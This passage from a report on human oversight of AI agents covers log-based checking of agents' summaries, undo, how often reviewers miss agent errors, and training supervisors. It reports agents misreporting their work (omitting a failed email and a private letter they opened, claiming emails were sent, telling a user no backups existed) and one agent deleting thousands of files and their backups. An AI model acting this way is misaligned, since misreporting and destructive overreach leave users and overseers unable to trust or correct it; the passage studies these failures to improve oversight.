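Software can do some of this checking before the user sees the summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing agents' accounts with raw logs as part of regular audits, and Yang and colleagues built a tool that makes this comparison for each report. A language model splits the report into claims, looks for the log entries relevant to each, and judges whether they support it. It returns its verdict with the evidence so that a person can check it.

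The tool caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When Yang and colleagues simply asked the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The people who labelled the claims may have made some of the same mistakes as the model, which would make the tool look better than it is.

Advani's results suggest that models judge poorly when asked only whether the agent succeeded. Advani measured how well five models could separate false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65 on the customer service tasks, even when given the full requirements. Confident closing words such as "successfully" made them more likely to accept a failed task. These models were older than the one Yang and colleagues used, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results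 comes from checking claim by claim.

Many checks don't need a language model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses ordinary code to check whether the agent called a tool, in what order events happened, and whether a file exists. It uses a model only for questions of meaning and gives that model the claim and the cited evidence, but not the conversation in which another model proposed the claim.

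If a tool looks only for false claims, an agent can pass by leaving things out. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which concerns evaluations of agents, argues that a checker needs both evidence for each claim and a fixed, complete set of records, so that it can see what is missing. A summary written for a user also needs to be checked against both.

### A worked example

Suppose the traveller asks her agent to tell her Lisbon hotel that she will arrive after 11 p.m., send Maria her itinerary, and put the late check-in in her calendar. She approves both emails and goes to lunch. Afterwards, she reads this summary:

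> I found your hotel booking, told the hotel that you will arrive after 11 p.m., and added the late check-in to your calendar.

The log has five entries.

| Time | Action and result in the log | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| 13:01 | Searched mail for "Lisbon hotel" and opened the booking confirmation | Yes |
| 13:02 | Searched mail for "arrival" and opened a letter from her clinic | **No** |
| 13:04 | Sent an email to the hotel; the mail service accepted it | Yes |
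| 13:05 | Tried to email Maria the itinerary; **failed**, connection timed out | **No** |
| 13:06 | Created the calendar event "Check-in after 23:00" | Yes |

A checker that starts with the summary finds three claims and a matching log entry for each. It might flag "told the hotel" as slightly too strong, since the log records only that the mail service accepted the message. Otherwise, the summary passes.

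The checker finds the omissions when it starts with the log instead. It marks every logged action that opened private information, changed something or failed, and looks for each one in the summary. The clinic's letter and the email to Maria are missing. Comparing the summary with the user's original request also shows that the email is missing, because she asked for three things and the summary covers only two, but it would not reveal the missing letter, which she never asked the agent to open.

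Checking the agent's claims would have been enough if it had written that it sent Maria the itinerary. *HINTBench* (2026), a set of test cases for agents, includes a case like this, in which the mail server times out but the agent reports that everyone has received the email.

The harness could also add the missing facts itself, since it already knows which calls failed and which messages the agent opened. The traveller would then see two more lines under the summary:

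> **Not sent:** itinerary to Maria (connection timed out). **Try again**
>
> **Also opened:** a letter from your clinic. **See why** · **Change access**

This is more reliable than asking the model to remember its failures. The harness would still have to detect that the letter was private and irrelevant to the request, and could get that wrong. Listing every message the agent opened would avoid that judgement but make the list longer. The list could be one click below the summary, with the total number of opened messages at the top.

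### Undo and someone to contact

A record of an agent's actions is of limited use if the user can do nothing about them. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files. He had asked it to work on copies. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the test area contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the original files, and the agent followed them while cleaning up.

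The agent immediately told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something. But backups protect users from an agent only if the agent can't delete them, and this one had also deleted the saved versions he needed to restore the files. The source for this is his own post, which has since disappeared. If it is accurate, he, unlike Lemkin, got an honest report but had no local history to restore from.

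Each entry in a record should therefore state whether the user can reverse the action, how, and by when. Replit's agent had backups that users could restore with one click, according to Masad's statement in NDTV, but that doesn't help much if the agent has told the user that no backups exist. Feng, Kim and colleagues point out that designers must also decide whether a stopped agent halts at once or finishes its current step, and how to roll back recent work. After pressing Stop, the traveller should see which steps the agent finished.

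The traveller can't undo the agent's reading of the clinic's letter, but she can reduce the agent's access and ask the developer whether the letter's contents were stored or passed on. To ask, she needs a person to contact, and the best place for that person's details is beside the log entry that worries her. A button could show her the relevant part of the log and then send it with her complaint.

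Masad himself contacted Lemkin and promised a refund and an investigation. Lemkin's posts had attracted a lot of attention, and most users can't expect the same response from a chief executive.

Correcting a false report takes effort too. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, users needed a median of three more messages to deal with the problem, and one in ten cases took nine or more. A complaint that identifies the failed step should shorten the exchange, because the agent or support staff can start there.

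### Whether more transparency creates false trust

Showing users more of what an agent did could make them trust it more than they should. A neat diagram looks like proof of careful work, even to someone who never opens any of the steps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users rarely engage with each detail, and that an explanation can anchor them to a wrong idea before they have formed their own.

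Both experiments with better displays give this worry some support. In Sheng and colleagues' test, developers' confidence in their findings rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants rated their understanding at 4.47 out of 5 with the graph and 3.88 without it, but they still misjudged 8 of 23 runs with the graph.

But people also performed better, so at least some of their extra confidence was justified. Wu and colleagues' participants were wrong in 16 of 23 sessions when they had only the chat, so hiding the steps would not have protected them. Even Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, though they argue that tools alone cannot fix tiredness, lack of expertise or an employer who rewards speed.

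The content of the display probably matters more than its length. A failed step or an unexpected file gives the user reason to doubt the result, whereas the model's explanation of its reasons mostly encourages her to agree. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents state what they tested, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. For the plug-in that froze, the agent could have reported that the plug-in had started with a stand-in program but that nobody had yet tried it with the real one. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports change people's decisions. A fair test would mix good runs with faulty ones and measure whether trust falls only for the faulty ones.

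## How well users catch agents' mistakes

Every agent run that Wu and colleagues showed people contained an error. Everyday users have a harder job, because much of an agent's work is fine and they don't know which parts aren't. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation by mixing correct and faulty work from a programming agent.

### Programmers and silent defects

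The 36 participants each completed six short Python programming tasks, such as adding up a member's charges or merging overlapping class times. The agent wrote its code directly into their file. Participants then had to run automatic checks, and could also read and edit the code, try it on their own examples or question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

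The researchers controlled whether the agent's first version was correct. In two tasks it was. In two others it had an error that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, an error that triggers no failed check or other warning. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero.

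Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking supervisors whether they were sure would have revealed little about whether they had missed something.

Most of them had not simply skipped the review. The table follows the 71 cases through the steps that usually led to a fix.

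| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The largest loss came early, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. A traveller does the same if she asks her booking agent whether everything is right. A task-specific check would be to compare the dates on her ticket with those on the conference website. In five cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect but did not see what it meant.

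Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend fits Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor needs to know the work. People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably better than others at finding the agent's errors.

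Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This gives some support to IMDA's suggestion that companies watch for very short review times, although part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. Measuring activity would have been less useful, because people who resolved defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably distinguished success from failure.

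Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. One correct task may have been enough to restore their trust.

I would be a mistake to lean on the second figure, though.

Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and they encountered a different mix of defects from the other group. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, their overall rates imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, while the two groups' counts total 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

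The overall 39% could have been much higher or lower with a different choice of six defects. Participants fixed 9 of 12 defects in the billing task but only 1 of 12 in the task on overlapping class times, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious.

Physicians, like programmers, often miss AI errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The paper reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

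### The shortcuts experienced developers take

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) looks at what people do when they work on their own problems rather than ones set in a laboratory. It draws on interviews with 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week.

The users did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it. They also split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because small tasks finished quickly. When they did notice trouble, it was often from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run.

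Reviewing the finished code was harder. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size, because someone who has not written the code has to work out how it fits together. Each time the agent fixed a fault, the developer had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something elsewhere.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

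- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its list of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Relying on tests fails when a defect is silent. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is probably even riskier, because people then check least where they are least able to notice an error. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt safer if they agreed. Comparing agents this way helps only if they tend to make different mistakes.

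Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and some of the developers varied their effort sensibly. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Checking everything is rarely realistic. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

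The interviews show which shortcuts people use, but not how many errors people miss when they use them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, who had looked for heavy users. The interviews also date from the summer of 2025, and developers who give agents longer tasks may have to supervise them differently.

### Supervising a web agent on manipulative sites

Supervision looks more successful in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025). They built 16 websites, each with one *dark pattern*, a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for agreeing to share data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on the other eight by watching recordings of it. Participants could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip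 the task if they objected.

Averaged over the 16 sites, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. The rate was higher with supervision on ten sites, the same on four and lower on two. The table shows the sites where people working alone did worst. The 22 people were split between the two columns, so one person's result changes a figure by about ten points.

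| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary demand for personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Optional registration presented as required | 40% | 25% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |

The supervisors deserve only part of the credit. Tang and colleagues had already tested Operator without a supervisor, and on every site it either avoided the dark pattern or stopped to ask the user. It stopped to ask on the five sites in the table, so the remaining failures there suggest that many people agreed to what the site wanted when the agent left the decision to them.

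People also avoided some dark patterns without noticing them. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This caution worked, but it would also stop many harmless tasks. Participants later reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of those they did alone.

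Tang and colleagues attribute this to *attentional tunnelling*, in which people look only at what the agent is looking at. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A traveller who watches an agent select a flight may check that flight carefully but miss a better one two rows below. Thirteen participants also had to guess why the agent had made its choices. The experiment used recordings, invented personal details and a 2025 agent, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. Attentional tunnelling seems more likely to apply to them, because it depends on how people watch.

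### How many errors get through

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's outputs are defective, and reviewers catch and correct a share *d* of those. The share of all outputs that are still defective after review is then

p(1 − d).

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same expression in a mathematical model of checking. With Dissanayake and colleagues' measured rate, *d* is 28/71, or about 0.39. If 10% of an agent's outputs contain a silent defect, then out of 1,000 outputs, reviewers correct 39 of the 100 defective ones and 61 get through (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.61). At the detection rate from the billing task, 25 would get through, and at the rate from the class times task, 92 would. The 10% is an illustration, and the true share depends on the agent and the work.

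A small chance of a defect getting through adds up over many tasks. If 2% of outputs are defective and a reviewer misses 60% of those, 1.2% of all outputs are defective and get through. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance that at least one defect gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.012)¹⁰⁰, or about 70%.

Whether adding reviewers helps depends on how many must object before anyone acts. Suppose three people review each output independently, each with a 39% chance of catching a defect. Together they catch 78% of defects if one objection is enough, but only 34% if a majority must object, which is worse than one reviewer alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. Eleven of the 12 people who faced the class times defect failed to fix it. At that rate, three reviewers would catch it only 23% of the time, even if one objection were enough.

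### Why people may miss more errors when errors are rare

The formula treats *p* and *d* as separate, but *d* may fall when *p* does. People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

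Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The setting also changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, though one would expect doctors to try harder in the hospital, where they believed the patients were real.

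People miss more problems when problems are rare, partly because those who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a problem. This is often sensible, since a doubtful item is probably harmless if nearly all items are. Knowing how rare the problems are does not remove the effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells and knew what proportion to expect. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students did worse than individuals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to reduce.

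Lijo's model gives another reason, which does not involve bias. A reviewer stops checking when another minute of it is expected to save less than a minute later. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, but wastes ten hours if missed, the reviewer should stop once the chance that an error remains falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. This stopping point is the same whether the agent's initial error rate was 20% or 2%. A more reliable agent therefore saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the errors that get through, unless it is so reliable that checking is not worth the time. A reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is will stop too early and may let through ten times as many errors.

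Lijo tested how a stated error rate affects an AI model's checking of figures in short business reports. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the model let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when it had the true rate. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on people who supervise agents.

Four of the six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment began with faulty code, probably a far higher share than most users encounter. Detection in ordinary use could therefore be lower than 39%. It could also be higher, since people know their own projects and bear the consequences if those projects fail. Anthropic's testers caught only 14% of dangerous commands hidden among harmless ones, which is a reason to expect a lower rate. However, approving a command is a different task from reviewing finished work.

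Even so, the low-prevalence effect does not make a more reliable agent worse overall. If the share of defective outputs falls from 10% to 2%, at most 2% can get through, even if the reviewer misses every defect. That is still much better than 6.1%. But the company gets less protection from the reviewer against the remaining errors than it thought.

### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

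These experiments measure how well people supervise on one occasion. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer."

Mitchell and colleagues say people need to watch agents while they work, because tests beforehand cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do and a review of the final output will miss some errors. But a working agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can analyse them, so people fall back on quick judgements. Each time they approve something quickly, they also miss a chance to practise looking for evidence, considering alternatives or working through the problem. Mitchell and colleagues argue that these skills fade without use, which makes the next review worse.

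The paper then describes a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements, and often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete or how often users object. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, their approvals count as successes. Training may then favour confident summaries, fewer interruptions and plans that are easy to skim, all of which make careful review less likely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is used as a proxy for correct work that someone has properly examined.

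The evidence for each step is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve faulty work and feel confident about it | Measured in experiments |
| Months of supervising agents make them worse at finding errors | Conjecture |
| Developers use approvals and similar signals to judge or train agents | Common practice, but the weight of careless approvals is unknown |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents' work harder to scrutinise | Conjecture |

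To test the second step, researchers would have to measure how well people find errors, have some of them supervise agents for several months while the others do the work by hand, and then measure both groups again. None of the experiments described here did this. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. But writing an essay with a model's help differs from supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity during the task does not show a lasting loss. Research on whether professionals lose skills when they use AI is more relevant.

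The last step has some indirect support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily, so training on preferences could plausibly reward the wrong qualities. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition systems on people's labels and found that correcting the labels improved the systems, so human errors can carry over into a trained model. Neither result shows that the full loop has occurred with an agent. Developers could interrupt the loop by having someone independently check a sample of approved work before they count approvals as successes.

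### The objection that people will adapt

People learned to judge search results, and they may learn to judge agents too. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They targeted their checks better and were better at recognising what the results meant, though they did not check more often.

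But this improvement followed feedback that most users never get. One participant said that an unexpected failure suggested "there might be a trap", and checked more thoroughly from then on. The traveller who approves a wrong hotel date may find out within weeks, but a developer may not discover a billing error for a year, and may not connect it with a particular review. Participants also still missed about half of the defects in the second round, and their average confidence hardly changed between rounds.

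Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The experiment neither supports nor refutes this claim about the future. A better reply is that experience with agents outside the laboratory did not predict success. People seem to adapt when someone shows them what they missed, and using an agent a lot does not by itself show them.

### The objection that better tools will solve the problem

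Wu and colleagues' graph of an agent's steps more than doubled the share of faulty runs that people judged correctly, so tools can help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a different design, with a less encouraging result. Its screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant screenshot. Twelve people used this screen to judge four answers from a web agent, and used an ordinary list of steps and screenshots to judge four others. Half the answers were wrong.

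Accuracy was 77.1% with the new screen and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. Judging by the published figures, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new screen, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

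This may be because the marks on the screen followed the agent's own reasoning, so the user saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. In an earlier session, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket held two. A display that repeats the agent's account more clearly can make the agent's mistakes more convincing. Evidence from outside the agent, such as the basket itself, would have been more useful.

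The experiment had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Many of them used the browser to redo the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the screens. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that tools alone are enough, and also want employers to limit long sessions, rotate reviewers and stop rewarding people for the number of approvals. The current evidence supports their doubt, but nobody has shown that those measures work for people who supervise agents.

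### The objection that better-aligned agents need less watching

Supervision may matter less if agents become more reliable at doing what users want, and this objection is stronger than Mitchell and colleagues allow. If users catch 39% of an agent's errors, 61% go uncaught. An agent that makes half as many errors would leave fewer uncaught even if nobody reviewed its work. A company that has to choose between a much better agent and a slightly more attentive reviewer will therefore often do better to invest in the agent.

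Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown that alignment can replace oversight, and that laws still require oversight for some systems. They add that alignment methods based on people's approval depend on the same judgement that they believe is deteriorating. This last reply assumes that the feedback loop exists, which remains a conjecture. It also applies less to training based on something other than approval, such as whether a calculation is correct.

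A low error rate doesn't measure how serious the remaining errors are. One wrong payment can do more harm than a hundred badly formatted tables, so it makes sense to keep reviewing irreversible actions after routine checks are no longer worthwhile.

Some mistakes also come from what the user left out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked their agent about ticket prices at a children's museum and an aquarium in Seattle, where residents of Washington State pay a different price. The agent assumed that the user was a state resident when it gave the museum's price but not when it gave the aquarium's, apparently because each website showed that price first. A better agent might have noticed the inconsistency, but it would still have had to ask where the user lived.

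## Training people to supervise agents

People can probably learn to supervise agents better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed more silent defects after they saw which ones they had missed. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective supervision: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. Training mainly provides knowledge and may help with attention, but the employer has to provide the power to intervene and the motivation.

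### What a course should cover

Suppose a company gives an accounts clerk an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, prepares payments for her approval and emails suppliers with questions. She first needs to know what the agent can do, including what it does without asking. She could learn this on a practice copy of the system by predicting, before each task, whether the agent will ask for approval. If she expects it to ask before changing a supplier's bank details and it doesn't, she will probably remember that it can change them without her approval.

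She also needs to know how agents commonly fail. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for reports of failures and sorted them into 23 kinds. The most common were running on without making progress (15.4% of reports), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan (11.5%), and claiming actions the agent never took (10.3%). These percentages may not reflect how often each failure happens, because many of the posts came from programming communities and people post about what annoys them. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a failure and how many participants had experienced it.

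The survey also suggests that trainers should present concrete cases of these failures, because a class asked what has gone wrong will give an incomplete list. When asked to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure, and the answers covered just 14 of the 23 kinds. After participants read short scenarios, at least one person recognised each kind from experience. For example, nobody had mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it had encountered it.

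Participants rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had not did. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the difference could also arise because people can't report failures they never noticed.

Few people could keep 23 kinds of failure in mind, so a course has to choose. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which patterns are worth teaching. Let *W* be the cases the AI got wrong, *C* the cases it got right, and *G* the cases that fit a pattern. Then

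coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of all errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong cases that fit the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Suppose the clerk's agent got 40 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and 12 of those errors were among the 60 invoices in foreign currencies. The coverage is 12/40, or 30%, and the error ratio is 12/48, or 0.25. One in five foreign invoices is wrong, compared with about 3% of the others, so this pattern is useful to tell her about. The pattern "complicated invoices" might cover more errors, but she could not easily act on it.

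Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, but note that a lower cutoff may make sense for risky work or very accurate models.

These patterns help the clerk decide what to check, but she should also consider how much damage a mistake could do. She should check a first payment to a new bank account even if the agent rarely gets one wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people what to scrutinise first and how to tell fluent output from correct output. They also suggest that users record their own judgement before they see the agent's. The clerk could write down roughly what the company owes a supplier before she opens the proposed payment, so that the agent's figure does not become her starting point.

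She then needs evidence that could expose an error. Comparing the account number with the company's own supplier records might reveal one, but rereading the agent's explanation probably would not. Asking the agent can also mislead her if her question contains a mistake. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* that users' errors carried over into an AI's replies and made its advice worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced how often the AI repeated users' wrong rankings, but errors still carried over. If the clerk suspects a duplicate invoice, she should ask the agent to list every invoice from that supplier, without mentioning her suspicion.

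A course should also give trainees clear reasons to stop the agent, such as work outside the task or repeated attempts at a step that keeps failing. They should practise stopping it so that they already know how in an emergency. But practice won't help if they get no chance to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases where users regain control only after a consequential action has begun or finished.

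Mitchell and colleagues also want training to cover fatigue, so that people recognise when their attention is slipping. The clerk might notice that she can't say what the last three payments were for. But people often misjudge how well they are doing, and knowing about AI may not help. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, from Neuroscience News, reports a study in which AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their abilities more than novices did. A fixed limit on session length is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on her noticing that she is tired.

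### What experiments on training have found

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people supervise an automated system better if they have seen it fail during training. The researchers had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested the cause and the repair.

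The students spent one session learning to find faults by hand. In a second session, they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. For the other half, the aid caught all ten.

Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It detected the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the difference almost disappeared, with 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group overlooking it. The warned group had apparently learned from the aid's first miss what the others had learned in training. So the training helped mostly by preventing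 the first mistake, which is valuable if that mistake is a large payment to a fraudster.

The training did not help with the final fault, which the aid misdiagnosed. About three quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information needed to see that it was wrong. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm.

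Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But both experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A clerk who has practised spotting wrong amounts may still believe an agent that falsely reports sending an email, so a course should include a realistic example of each main kind of failure.

A more pessimistic review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Bahner and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since their training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. An employer should expect training to reduce missed errors, and should keep other safeguards.

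Just reading about an AI system's limits seems to help less than practice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian secondary-school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. The second text took about three and a half minutes longer to read. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of the puzzles.

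Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct advice, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they made the right choice 57% of the time, compared with 62% in the other group.

This general suspicion would do more harm in ordinary work, where most of an AI's output may be correct. If only one in ten pieces of advice had been wrong and the students had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 62% and 77%. The experiment was small enough to have missed a real benefit, but it still gives reason to be wary of courses that mainly tell people to be careful.

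A longer workshop with practical exercises had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how language models fail and practised judging answers and improving questions. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with an AI chatbot. For each problem, the researchers gave them a question to ask the chatbot, but half of these questions left out important information.

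Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, while the others accepted 66.7%. When workshop pupils used an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final marks were modestly higher.

The pupils practised on unrelated topics, so they seem to have learned a transferable habit. However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable and excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test. They also did not measure whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, which supervisors of agents often need to do.

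Stringham and colleagues taught people about specific weaknesses instead. Their 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use an AI model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

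People's predictions became worse in four subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit. A vague lesson about an agent's strengths could likewise lead a clerk to trust the agent with invoices it handles badly.

### How to tell whether a course works

AI developers offer public courses, such as Anthropic's AI Fluency and OpenAI's Academy, and some companies train the users of their own agents, as X0PA does for recruiters. An employer choosing between these programmes should ask what each provider measures, because the records that are easiest to collect are the least useful for judging how well people supervise agents.

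| What the provider records | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Attendance or completion | The person took the course |
| Participants' ratings | They feel better informed |
| Quiz results | They remember the material |
| A test on work with known errors | They can find errors when they know it is a test |
| Planted errors in later work | They find errors while doing the job |

Participants' self-ratings can be misleading. Puppart and Aru's students who read the longer text said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they handled its advice no better. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. Attending training may satisfy the EU's AI literacy duty, but it does not show that anyone can supervise an agent.

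A good test mixes correct work with faulty work. The provider should test trainees with different examples before and after the course, and compare their results with those of people who have not yet taken it.

### Planted errors

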